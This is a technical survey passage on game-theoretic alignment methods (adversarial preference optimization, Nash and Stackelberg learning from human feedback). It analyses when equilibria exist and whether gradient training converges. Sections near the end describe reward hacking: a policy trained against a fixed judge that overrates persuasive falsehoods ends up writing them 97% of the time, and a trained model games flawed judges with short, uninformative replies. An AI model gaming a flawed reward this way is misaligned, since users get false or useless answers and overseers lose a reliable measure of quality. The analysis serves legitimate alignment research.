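The trained version of adversarial preference optimization is general-sum, so Sion's theorem doesn't cover it. But a 1965 theorem by J. B. Rosen guarantees a Nash equilibrium for general-sum games with the same kind of choice sets, as long as each player's objective is continuous and concave in that player's own choice. The judge minimizes a convex Bradley–Terry loss and the policy maximizes a concave objective, so this game also has an equilibrium if the scores are bounded.

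### What changes when the players are networks

Training changes a network's weights, and averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their outputs. Suppose a judge scores an answer as $a\,b\,y$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights and $y$ is a feature of the answer. The slope is 1 when both weights are 1 and when both are −1, but averaging those two settings gives a slope of 0. The convexity that Sion's theorem relies on is therefore missing, and an equilibrium may or may not exist.

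Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) show in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that the existence of an equilibrium can depend on whether the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. If it can, that copy and a constant discriminator form a Nash equilibrium, because no discriminator can separate the copy from the data, and the generator gains nothing by changing when the discriminator is constant. Otherwise, the game may have no equilibrium. They prove that none exists for several kinds of GAN, including the original one, when the data are normally distributed and more spread out than the generator's output can be.

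One of their cases is the Wasserstein GAN, whose payoff has the same linear form as adversarial preference optimization's. The judge scores points on a line, and its score can't change faster than the position does. Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generator can choose any mean but a standard deviation of at most 1. The generator gets closest to the data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

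Against that generator, the best judge scores each point by its distance from zero, because the real data are more spread out. Real points then score 1.60 on average and generated points 0.80. If the judge stays fixed, the generator can raise its average score to 3.00 by moving its mean to 3, although its output then resembles the data less. The judge then scores points on that side lower, and the generator can raise its score by moving again.

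The order of play shows the same problem. The game's value depends on who commits first, so there is no saddle point. The generator can keep the real data's lead down to 0.80 if it commits first, but if the judge commits first, it can't guarantee any lead. This is because the real data are a mixture of normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and different means. At least one of those distributions scores as high as the real data do on average, and the generator can choose it.

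The game here has no equilibrium because the generator can't mix. If it could draw a new mean for every sample from a normal distribution with variance 3, it would reproduce the data exactly, and this generator and a constant judge would form an equilibrium. A KL limit can also prevent a policy from matching the experts, but a saddle point still exists because the set of permitted policies includes all their mixtures. Farnia and Ozdaglar also give an exception in which the data are less spread out than the generator's output. The generator can't match the data, but the Wasserstein games still have an equilibrium.

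A large language model can approximate mixtures of answer distributions far better than this generator can, so the idealised result is a more plausible guide for language models, though it still guarantees nothing for a particular network. A developer could also mix explicitly by keeping several policies and drawing one at random for each answer, but would have to store them all. Mixing judges only requires averaging their scores. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) lists such mixed equilibria among the substitutes researchers have proposed, alongside proximal equilibria and local minimax points. It adds that a finite number of samples can also leave a GAN without an equilibrium.

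Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether GAN training ends at a Nash equilibrium in practice. They trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At an equilibrium, the generator's loss couldn't have fallen further. In all six cases it fell quickly, and the images lost their quality. This shows that training hadn't reached an equilibrium, but it doesn't prove that these games have none.

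This result is a reason not to freeze a judge after adversarial training and reuse it as a reward model, since the judge may have worked well only because it kept adapting. Human comparisons might make a language model's judge more robust than these discriminators, and a developer could test this by repeating the experiment with that judge and its policy.

### Existence when one player commits first

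A Stackelberg equilibrium needs less. In a zero-sum game where the policy leads, it maximises its worst-case payoff,

$$W(\pi)=\min_r U(\pi,r).$$

If the judge's choices form a closed and bounded set and the payoff is continuous, the minimum exists for every policy. $W$ then changes continuously with the policy, by a theorem of Claude Berge, so it has a maximum on any closed and bounded set of policies. The argument doesn't use convexity, so the result also holds for network weights within fixed bounds. In the example with normal distributions, the generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 solves the game in which it leads, although no Nash equilibrium exists. The argument does need boundedness, which is why the existence theorem for Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization requires a limit on the range of the gaps.

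Farnia and Ozdaglar define a family of equilibria that connects the two concepts. The judge may adjust to any change in the generator, but it pays a cost for moving:

$$V_\lambda(G,D)=\max_{D'}\;V(G,D')-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|D'-D\|^2.$$

A Nash equilibrium of this new payoff is a proximal equilibrium of the original game. When $\lambda=0$, the judge adjusts freely, which gives the Stackelberg game with the generator leading. As $\lambda$ grows, the judge becomes fixed, which gives the ordinary Nash condition. The best generator in a Wasserstein GAN is provably part of a proximal equilibrium under certain conditions.

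When they repeated the freezing experiment but let the discriminator adjust slightly, image quality held up in five of the six cases. Training on $V_\lambda$ from the start also raised an automatic measure of image quality and variety in all four settings, in one case from 2.52 to 4.23. Both results suggest that these judges are useful as long as they can still adjust.

In general-sum games, whether an equilibrium exists also depends on ties among the follower's best responses. If the best response is always unique, it changes continuously with the leader's choice, so an optimum exists. If there are ties, the leader's payoff depends on which best response the follower picks. An optimum still exists if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, but may not otherwise.

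Suppose the judge leads by setting a gap $g$ between its scores for a good and a bad answer. The judge's loss is $g^2$ plus the probability that the policy writes the bad answer. Without a KL penalty, the policy writes the good answer whenever $g$ is positive and is indifferent when $g$ is zero. If an indifferent policy writes the good answer, the judge chooses $g=0$ and its loss is zero. If an indifferent policy writes the bad answer, the judge needs a positive gap, but a smaller positive gap always gives a lower loss, so no best choice exists.

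A KL penalty removes this problem by making the policy's best response unique. If the reference policy writes both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the judge's best gap is about 0.28, and the policy writes the good answer 94% of the time.

Ties are harder to avoid when the judge follows. If a judge is fitted only to comparisons, adding a constant to all its scores doesn't change the fit, so the leading policy's payoff isn't well defined. Many judges may also fit the comparisons equally well while scoring new answers differently. A regularising term like the one Gauthier and colleagues use makes the best response unique, but which of the tied judges is selected then depends on the regulariser rather than the human data.

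### What the policy is like at equilibrium

With a sufficiently flexible judge, the equilibrium policy copies the expert distribution. Suppose the game includes a KL penalty and the permitted judges include

$$r^*(y)=\beta\log\frac{gold(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}.$$

Substituting these scores into the exponential formula makes the expert distribution the policy's best response. Against that policy, every judge gives the policy's answers and the experts' answers the same average score, so changing the judge can't improve its objective. The equilibrium judge's scores still differ from answer to answer, because if they were all equal, the KL penalty would pull the policy back to the reference.

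A bounded judge may be unable to produce these scores. Suppose the reference policy writes the only expert answer once in a million attempts, scores can range over 5 units, $\beta$ is 0.5, and no human comparisons limit the judge. The judge gives the expert answer the highest score and every other answer the lowest, which multiplies the odds of the expert answer by about 22,000. At equilibrium, the policy writes it only about 2% of the time.

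When human comparisons limit the judge more tightly, the policy can do better than a copy. Let $V$ be the largest average lead over the experts that any permitted policy can secure under every permitted judge, with a hard KL limit in place of the penalty. The equilibrium policy achieves $V$. If the true reward $r^\circ$ is one of the permitted judges, then

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r^\circ]-\mathbb E_{gold}[r^\circ]\;\ge\;V.$$

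If the KL limit allows the policy to copy the experts, $V$ is at least zero, because a copy never does worse than they do. The equilibrium policy is then at least as good as the experts on average.

The policy can also outperform the experts. Suppose the experts are right 90% of the time, and every permitted judge scores right answers at least one point above wrong ones on average. A policy that reproduces only the experts' right answers then scores at least 0.1 points higher than the experts on average under every permitted judge. The expert answers therefore set a minimum standard for the policy, and the comparisons determine how far it can safely exceed that standard.

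Both parts of this guarantee depend on the anchor data. If the experts make mistakes that the comparisons don't flag, training doesn't discourage the policy from making them too. If the comparisons rule out the true reward, the guarantee weakens. When some permitted judge comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every answer, the bound becomes $V-2\varepsilon$, because the error can raise the policy's average score by up to $\varepsilon$ and lower the experts' by up to $\varepsilon$. The judge must be accurate on the equilibrium policy's answers as well as the experts'.

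This is a serious problem when the target is reflective approval, because nobody has a sample of answers known to meet that standard. A developer can collect answers from thoughtful experts, but the game then trains the policy to match those answers, including any errors that more reflection would have corrected. If 5% of the experts' answers are persuasive falsehoods, a policy that matches them exactly will also give persuasive falsehoods 5% of the time. If the judge can't tell the policy's answers from the experts' answers, we learn only that the policy has matched the experts.

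Permitting a wider range of judges makes it more likely that one of them represents reflective approval. But each added judge can only lower $V$ or leave it unchanged, and if all judges are permitted, the policy just copies the experts again. To do better than the experts, the policy needs evidence about where people would disagree with them after further reflection. This evidence has to come from outside the game, for example from comparisons that people made after long deliberation.

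### Games between two policies

Some researchers keep the judge fixed and set up the game between two policies that compete for its preference. The judge is a preference model that takes two answers and gives the probability $P(y\succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$.

One motivation is that a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with 65% of the votes, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. No set of scores can represent this, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

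Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$ on both players, the payoff is

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})+\tau D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{ref}).$$

The win rate is linear in each policy, so Sion's theorem gives an equilibrium. It is unique, and both players use the same policy there. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness with a condition from Rosen's work. For any two pairs of policies, the win rates cancel because the two players' chances of winning add up to 1. This leaves a sum of KL divergences that is zero only if the pairs are identical. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends existence and uniqueness to conversations with several turns. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*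 (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

In the cyclic example, with no KL penalty, the equilibrium policy writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. It wins exactly half its comparisons against each of the three answers.

Munos and colleagues also give an algorithm, Nash-MD, in which the policy improves at each step against a blend of itself and the reference policy. After $T$ steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This bound applies to the latest policy, whereas many algorithms for such games converge only on average and would require storing past policies. It assumes that the policy has a separate probability for every answer and that win rates are known exactly. Even then, with the $\tau=0.008$ and 10,000 steps of their experiments,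 the bound is 12.5, which is too loose to constrain the final policy much. The version for language models also takes single gradient steps and blends the policies token by token, which isn't the same as blending their distributions over whole answers.

They tested the method on summarising forum posts. A policy trained by self-play, against its current version, beat an ordinary RLHF policy 74% of the time according to the preference model used in training. A larger language model, PaLM 2, preferred the self-play policy only 49% of the time. The 74% includes the KL terms, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some of the advantage probably came from fitting the training judge. The best Nash-MD policy won 60% of its comparisons under PaLM 2. The researchers caution that they didn't design the experiment to show which method is better, since RLHF used a different judge.

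### A follower that sees the answer

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) use two policies, a leader and a follower. The leader answers first and tries to write an answer that is hard to improve on. The follower then reads that answer and tries to improve on it.

In the cyclic example, the follower can beat any answer. Without KL penalties, the leader always writes A, which loses to C but gets 40% of the votes. Against their strongest opponents, B would get 35% and C 25%. Because the follower sees the actual answer before responding, the leader does worse than the 50% it could guarantee in the Nash game, but its choice is consistent.

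With positive KL penalties and a reference policy that gives every answer some probability, the equilibrium exists and is unique. For each leader's answer $y$, the exponential formula gives the follower's only best response. Substituting it into the objective gives the leader's answer the score

$$s(y)=-\tau_F\log\mathbb E_{y'\sim\omega_{ref}(\cdot\mid y)}\Big[\exp\big(-P(y\succ y')/\tau_F\big)\Big],$$

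where $\omega_{ref}$ is the follower's reference policy and $\tau_F$ its penalty weight. The leader then faces an ordinary RLHF problem with one solution. The proof by Pásztor and colleagues uses a slightly different score that leaves out the follower's KL cost, but this doesn't affect uniqueness. Without penalties, an equilibrium in which neither player randomises always exists, though there may be several. If the three groups of people were equal in size, for instance, the leader could choose any of the three answers.

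Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm takes gradient steps for both players, with the follower learning faster. Results for games of this kind guarantee that the average of the policies converges when each answer has its own probability. This guarantee relies on convexity, which is lost when the policies are neural networks. Pásztor and colleagues leave open whether the latest policy converges.

In the experiments, one language model played both roles, with an added instruction to improve the previous answer when it was the follower. Five reward models scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with the last two giving higher scores to simpler and shorter answers. The preference model counted how many of the five scored each answer higher. Its preferences formed cycles among the 20 answers compared for 57% of the test prompts. The table shows how often each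 player's answer won against that of a policy trained with Nash-MD, according to this preference model.

| Model size | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% |

The follower clearly won only with the smallest model, even though it takes two attempts to produce an answer. Training did teach it to revise. The smallest model's follower improved on Nash-MD's answers 60% of the time, whereas the Nash-MD policy, given the same instruction, improved on its own answers only 49% of the time.

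A follower can also help a user whose taste differs from the majority's. When the preferences of three equal groups of users form a cycle, three samples from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite answer 70% of the time. A leader's answer followed by two revisions always includes the favourite, because it covers the whole cycle.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter judge and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares the answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower, so the gains weren't limited to the training judge. A DPO model with the same starting point reached 33.4%. But on a test of following precise instructions, the follower scored 61.9%, compared with 71.7% for the leader and 75.2% for the DPO model. The comparison didn't include a Nash-MD policy,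 so it doesn't show whether the order of play helped.

### What is lost when the judge isn't a player

There is a good argument against making a perfect preference model a player in the game. Munos and colleagues prove that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best reward model depends on which policy wrote the compared answers, so it has to change with the policy even with unlimited data. A perfect preference model can stay fixed, because the probability that people prefer one answer to another doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

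Learned preference models make mistakes. The preference model in the summarisation experiment agreed with people on about 78% of the test pairs, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the analysis of Nash learning assumes a known preference model, so the convergence result doesn't account for the judge's errors.

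The second policy doesn't correct those errors either. It looks for answers that the judge prefers, and an overrated answer helps whichever player writes it. At the Nash equilibrium,

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{ref}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau\big).$$

Suppose the judge gives a persuasive falsehood a 90% chance of beating an honest answer, and the reference policy writes the falsehood 1% of the time. The falsehood's chance of beating the equilibrium policy is 40 percentage points higher than the honest answer's. With $\tau=0.05$, this multiplies the odds of writing the falsehood by $e^8$, or about 3,000, so the equilibrium policy writes it 97% of the time. The equilibrium exists and is unique, but nearly all of its answers are false.

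The experiments by Pásztor and colleagues include a milder case. When the follower learned no faster than the leader, the 1.5-billion-parameter model achieved its highest score, beating its starting point in 85% of comparisons, by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. Two of the five judges, those for verbosity and complexity, favour short and simple answers, but they can contribute at most 40 of those 85 percentage points. The judges for helpfulness, correctness and coherence must therefore have preferred the new answers at least 75% of the time on average.

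These three judges had agreed with human ratings on only 59% to 61% of the validation pairs. The researchers say the training successfully optimised an objective that produced undesirable answers. Neither player was rewarded for exposing the judges' mistakes, and the judges stayed fixed, so more training could not have corrected those mistakes.

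## Do alternating gradient updates reach an equilibrium?

A game can have a good equilibrium that training never reaches. Each player takes small gradient steps on an objective that changes whenever the other player updates. Even when each player has only one parameter, these steps can circle the equilibrium forever. Penalties like the ones developers already use can make them spiral inward instead. For games between neural networks, the known theorems cover special cases, and some are negative results.

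### One parameter each

Suppose the expert's answer to a prompt is 0, the policy's answer is a number $\theta$, and the judge scores an answer $y$ as $\phi y$. The policy's score minus the expert's score is then $\phi\theta$. The policy changes $\theta$ to raise this difference and the judge changes $\phi$ to lower it, as in the objective of adversarial preference optimization. The only equilibrium is $\theta=\phi=0$, where the policy gives the expert's answer and the judge scores all answers equally.

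If both players move at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the updates are

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+0.1\,\phi_t,\qquad \phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-0.1\,\theta_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives $\theta_{t+1}^2+\phi_{t+1}^2=1.01\,(\theta_t^2+\phi_t^2)$, so each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 1.005. The pair spirals outwards and is 37% further from the equilibrium after each loop of about 63 rounds.

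With alternating steps, the judge updates using the policy's new answer, so $\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-0.1\,\theta_{t+1}$. The quantity $\theta^2+\phi^2+0.1\,\theta\phi$ now stays exactly constant, so $(\theta,\phi)$ moves around a nearly circular ellipse and never converges to the equilibrium.

Let $\theta$ measure how much longer the policy's answers are than the expert's. While $\theta$ is positive, the judge keeps learning to penalize length more. The penalty is therefore strongest when the policy reaches the right length ($\theta = 0$), so the policy goes on to write answers that are too short. The judge starts to reduce the penalty only after that happens.

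Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, study this game with the losses used for image generators. They prove that simultaneous steps move away from the equilibrium at any step size. In their simulations, alternating steps followed stable cycles. Giving one player several steps per round doesn't stop the cycling, and smaller steps only slow it down.

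The version of adversarial preference optimization that Cheng and colleagues trained behaves slightly better. Its judge minimises $\log(1+e^{\phi\theta})$, while the policy still maximises $\phi\theta$. With very small steps, $\theta^2/2+\phi^2$ falls at the rate $\theta\phi\tanh(\theta\phi/2)$, which is never negative, so $\theta$ and $\phi$ spiral in towards the equilibrium. But this rate becomes tiny near the equilibrium. Starting from $\theta=1$ and $\phi=0$ with steps of 0.1, it takes roughly 16,000 rounds to get ten times closer, and 1.6 million more for the next factor of ten. Mescheder and colleagues found similarly slow convergence with the modified generator loss that GAN practitioners prefer.

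### How penalties damp the cycle

Now give each player a quadratic penalty of weight $w$. The policy maximises $\phi\theta-\tfrac w2\theta^2$ and the judge minimises $\phi\theta+\tfrac w2\phi^2$. With $w=0.5$, the alternating steps become

$$\theta_{t+1}=0.95\,\theta_t+0.1\,\phi_t,\qquad \phi_{t+1}=0.95\,\phi_t-0.1\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

One round is a linear map with determinant $0.95^2$. Its two eigenvalues are complex conjugates, so each has modulus 0.95. The distance to the equilibrium therefore shrinks by an average factor of 0.95 a round and falls to a tenth in about 45 rounds. The updates still converge if only one player is penalized, but the factor is then 0.975 and the same progress takes 90 rounds.

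Simultaneous steps also converge at this weight, with a factor of 0.955. But they spiral outwards again if the weight falls below about 0.05, whereas alternating steps of this size converge with any small positive weight.

The policy's penalty corresponds to the usual KL penalty. If the policy's answers are normally distributed around $\theta$ with variance 1, their KL divergence from a reference distribution with the same variance centred at $\theta_{ref}$ is exactly $(\theta-\theta_{ref})^2/2$, so $\beta$ plays the role of $w$. For a language model, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic for small changes in the weights. The penalty that limits reward hacking therefore also damps oscillation, though only weakly when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.05$ and no penalty on the judge, getting ten times closer to the equilibrium takes about 920 rounds.

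The equivalent for the judge is anything that keeps it close to a judge fitted to human choices. In adversarial preference optimization, the loss on human comparisons does this, because it curves upwards as the judge moves away from the best fit, much as a quadratic penalty does.

Penalties can also move the equilibrium. Suppose the reference policy is centred at 1. If only the policy has a penalty, of weight 0.5, the equilibrium answer is still the expert's 0, because the judge settles at a slope of −0.5, which offsets the pull of the reference. If a penalty of the same weight also pulls the judge's slope towards zero, the policy ends at 0.2. If human comparisons pull the slope towards −0.5 instead, the policy ends at 0 again. Good anchor data can therefore damp the oscillation without moving the equilibrium.

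### Convergence from nearby

Mescheder and colleagues analyse larger games by approximating one round of training with a linear map near the equilibrium. If every eigenvalue of that map has modulus below 1, training that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges at a geometric rate. Convergence depends partly on whether the real and generated data both spread over the whole space or lie on thin surfaces within it, as images tend to.

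| Method | Data spread over the whole space | General case |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | Converges | Need not converge |
| Wasserstein GAN, with or without its usual gradient penalty | Need not converge | Need not converge |
| Noise added to the samples | Converges | Converges |
| Penalty on the discriminator's slope at real or generated samples | Converges | Converges |

The last method works because the discriminator should be flat at equilibrium, when the generated data match the real data. Without the penalty, training may not push the discriminator to become flat. In the one-parameter game, the penalty is on $\phi$.

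The theorem for this penalty makes two demanding assumptions, that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from them. It also does not specify how close to the equilibrium training has to start. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, which resembles the first column, but a dataset with one expert answer per prompt is more like the second.

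A method can fail this test and still work well in practice, as Mescheder and colleagues note of the Wasserstein GAN with its usual gradient penalty. Their own slope penalty made training stable on images from 1,000 categories, where a GAN without it soon produced only a few kinds of image.

Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove convergence from any starting point, but for a narrower class of games. The payoff must be strongly convex in one player's parameters and strongly concave in the other's, so that it curves at least a certain amount in every direction. Let $\kappa_x$ and $\kappa_y$ be the ratios of the largest to the smallest curvature for the two players, and let $\kappa_{xy}$ measure how strongly they interact relative to the smallest curvatures. Ignoring constants and a logarithm of the target accuracy, the number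 of rounds required is

$$\kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}^2\ \text{ for simultaneous steps,}\qquad \kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}\big(\sqrt{\kappa_x}+\sqrt{\kappa_y}\big)\ \text{ for alternating steps.}$$

The first expression is exact for the worst game in the class and the second is an upper bound, so alternating steps are provably faster when the players interact strongly. In the one-parameter game, $\kappa_x=\kappa_y=1$ and $\kappa_{xy}=1/w$. With $w=0.01$, simultaneous steps at their best step size take about 46,000 rounds to get ten times closer to the equilibrium, while alternating steps of size 1 take about 230.

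The difference was just as large in some of the experiments by Lee and colleagues. In one game with 100 parameters per player, simultaneous steps took 104,220 gradient computations and alternating steps took 568. When they trained a Wasserstein GAN on small colour photographs, simultaneous updates scored 45.0 and alternating updates 24.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. The theorem doesn't cover that GAN, so this is evidence that alternation helps beyond the games for which they proved it.

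In another proposed variant, a player responds to where the other would be after a longer step. In the one-parameter game without penalties, if the judge reacts to the answer the policy would give after a step twice as long as its actual one, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% a round instead of staying the same. On the photographs, a version of this method scored 23.8, hardly better than plain alternation.

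For a language model, the KL penalty provides some of the curvature these rates require, because it is strongly convex in the answer probabilities. But its gradient grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, which violates another of the theorem's conditions. Training also adjusts the network's weights rather than the probabilities in which the penalty is strongly convex.

### Letting the judge learn faster

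When the payoff isn't convex-concave, it matters which player can adjust to the other. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) defines a local version of the Stackelberg outcome, called a local minimax point. If the policy leads, the judge is at a local best response at such a point, and the policy can't gain from a small move once the judge has made a small adjustment in response.

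One of their examples, with the signs changed so that the policy maximises, has the payoff

$$U(\theta,\phi)=\theta^2-5\theta\phi+\phi^2.$$

If the judge stays at $\phi=0$, the policy gains $\theta^2$ by moving away from zero, so $(0,0)$ isn't a Nash equilibrium. But the judge's best response to $\theta$ is $\phi=2.5\,\theta$, which gives the policy $-5.25\,\theta^2$, so the policy does best by staying at zero if the judge responds. A frozen judge can't respond to keep the policy in place, which may be why the images deteriorated when Farnia and Ozdaglar froze their discriminators.

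Whether gradient steps settle at this point depends on the players' speeds. Suppose the judge learns $\gamma$ times as fast as the policy and both take very small steps. Then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\frac{2\theta-5\phi}{\gamma},\qquad \frac{d\phi}{dt}=5\theta-2\phi.$$

The pair spirals inwards if $\gamma$ is above 1, circles if it equals 1, and spirals outwards if it is below 1. In other games, convergence may require a much larger ratio.

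Jin and colleagues prove that, as $\gamma$ grows without limit, the stable resting points of gradient training are the local minimax points, except possibly where the judge's payoff has no curvature in some direction. At a fixed $\gamma$, a local minimax point may be unstable, or training may settle at a point that isn't local minimax. The theorem covers only points where training could settle, so it doesn't rule out a run that cycles forever. Some games have no local minimax point.

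For reward models, the exceptions are hard to avoid, because many sets of weights fit the comparisons equally well. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows that, in such flat cases, training may still avoid a desirable point even when the players learn at different speeds. Looking one step ahead before each update can fix this under mild conditions. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) likewise finds that gradient methods often fail at minimax points that are not well-curved.

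The first one-parameter game is an extreme example because $\phi\theta$ has no curvature in $\phi$. Mescheder and colleagues found that using different speeds did not help in their version of it. If the judge has a penalty of weight $w$ and learns fast, it stays close to $\phi=-\theta/w$. The policy then follows the gradient $-\theta/w$ directly to zero.

Another approach adds the steering term to the policy's gradient. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) prove that, in a zero-sum game, every stable resting point of the resulting updates is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. The payoff $\theta^2-5\theta\phi+\phi^2$ shows how this works. The judge's response changes by 2.5 for each unit of $\theta$, so the policy's full gradient is

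$$(2\theta-5\phi)+2.5\,(2\phi-5\theta)=-10.5\,\theta.$$

The judge's parameter has cancelled out, so the policy's parameter moves towards zero whichever player learns faster. As with unrolled GANs, the extra term matters only when the judge has not yet reached its best response to the current policy.

Fiez and colleagues extend the analysis to a judge that takes noisy gradient steps and learns faster than the policy. In zero-sum games, they show convergence to Stackelberg equilibria. In general-sum games, they show convergence only to stable resting points, which may not be Stackelberg equilibria, and give a finite-time bound for training that starts near a stable equilibrium. In their GAN experiments, the extra term removed the cycling that simultaneous gradient steps produced. This term is impractical for a large judge, as is the exact form of foresighted policy optimization.

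A developer can also train the judge almost to its optimum before every policy step. Jin and colleagues give a guarantee for this case that doesn't require the payoff to be convex or concave. Let $W$ be the policy's payoff after the judge's best response. If the judge is always within $\varepsilon$ of that response, then after $T$ policy steps the average squared gradient of a smoothed version of $W$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt T+\varepsilon$. The method therefore approaches a point where $W$ is nearly flat, which may not be a maximum. In the worst case, making the gradient ten times smaller can take 10,000 times as many steps. The guarantee covers only zero-sum games and applies to a policy drawn at random from the whole run.

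### Games that gradient methods can't solve

When a developer trains a single network, each sufficiently small exact gradient step lowers the loss, so training can't return to an earlier point. With two opposed players, there is generally no single quantity that both players' updates lower, which makes finding even an approximate local equilibrium much harder in the worst case.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, consider smooth payoffs that are neither convex for the minimising player nor concave for the maximising one. They look for a pair of choices from which neither player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by moving a short distance. Such a pair always exists if that distance is short enough. But finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing Nash equilibria of general games, and no fast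 general method is known for either problem.

They also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on any conjecture about PPAD. An algorithm that can only query the payoff and its gradient may need exponentially many queries in the number of parameters. By contrast, finding an approximate local minimum of a single smooth function takes a number of queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, with no such dependence.

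Both hardness results use linear constraints that make one player's permitted choices depend on the other's. Adversarial preference optimization doesn't have such constraints, because each of its two KL limits applies to only one player. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when every parameter can range from 0 to 1 independently of the others.

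Coupled constraints would make the problem harder. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), it can be PPAD-hard even when the payoff is linear in each player's choice, provided the players have different constraints. The constraints could become coupled if a developer required the judge to reach a certain accuracy on the policy's current answers. The idealised game of adversarial preference optimization avoids this difficulty because its payoff is linear in each player's choice and its constraints are separate.

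These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every game in a broad class, but they don't show that any particular game between a policy and a judge is hard.

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that training can also settle into a cycle that contains no equilibrium. One of their examples adds a small term to the first one-parameter game:

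$$U=\phi\theta+\varepsilon\Big(\frac{\theta^2}{2}-\frac{\theta^4}{4}\Big).$$

With a small positive $\varepsilon$, the pair moves away from $(0,0)$ if it starts nearby and toward it if it starts far away. Either way, it ends up circling $(0,0)$ at a distance of about 1.15. Methods that look a step ahead solve the game without the extra term, but they get stuck in a cycle when the term is included.

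A penalty of $\tfrac w2\phi^2$ on the judge can remove this cycle. Once $w$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, no cycle can persist under very small steps, and $(0,0)$ becomes stable. The penalty has to outweigh whatever pushes the policy away from the equilibrium.

In another of their examples, the good solution is stable, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels runs that approach from outside. Training would reach the solution only if it started inside the cycle, which is a reason to fit both the policy and the judge to human data before the game begins.

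Hsieh and colleagues' theorem covers sampled gradients and alternating updates, including several steps by one player for each step by the other. It assumes that the random errors average zero and that step sizes shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. If a run starts near an attracting cycle with small enough steps, it converges to the cycle with high probability. The theorem doesn't cover constant steps or the Adam optimiser, but both failed on these examples in simulations. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

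### What language-model training adds

The table compares four common features of language-model training with the assumptions of these theorems.

| Feature | Theorems that allow it | Theorems that don't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients | Hsieh and colleagues; the two-timescale results of Fiez and colleagues | Mescheder and colleagues; Jin and colleagues; Lee and colleagues |
| Few rounds | Rates by Lee and colleagues; the bound by Jin and colleagues for a nearly optimal judge | Results about where training eventually settles |
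| Clipped updates | Local stability results, if clipping never acts near the equilibrium | Rates from any starting point, and results that require unbiased gradients |
| A judge retrained from scratch | The bound by Jin and colleagues for a nearly optimal judge | Results that follow the judge's small steps |

Sampling error makes the lack of damping a bigger problem. In the one-parameter game, suppose each gradient has an independent random error with standard deviation 1. Without penalties, after 1,000 alternating rounds, these errors typically move the pair a distance of 4.5 from where it would otherwise be. With penalties of weight 0.5 on both players, the policy's answer fluctuates around the equilibrium with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Smaller steps reduce this fluctuation, which is why the theorems for sampled gradients use a shrinking step size.

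Whether a few rounds can reveal a cycle depends on how far each player trains per round. Three alternating steps of size 0.1 cover only a twentieth of a loop, too little to distinguish a cycle from progress. But suppose $\theta$ and $\phi$ can range from −1 to 1 and each player trains fully in its turn. If the policy starts at 1, the judge moves to −1, the policy moves to −1, the judge moves to 1, and the policy returns to 1, completing a cycle in two rounds. Adversarial preference optimization also trains both players a long way in each round, so its third-round failure could be a reversal of this kind, though the experiment can't distinguish that from the effect of a badly trained judge.

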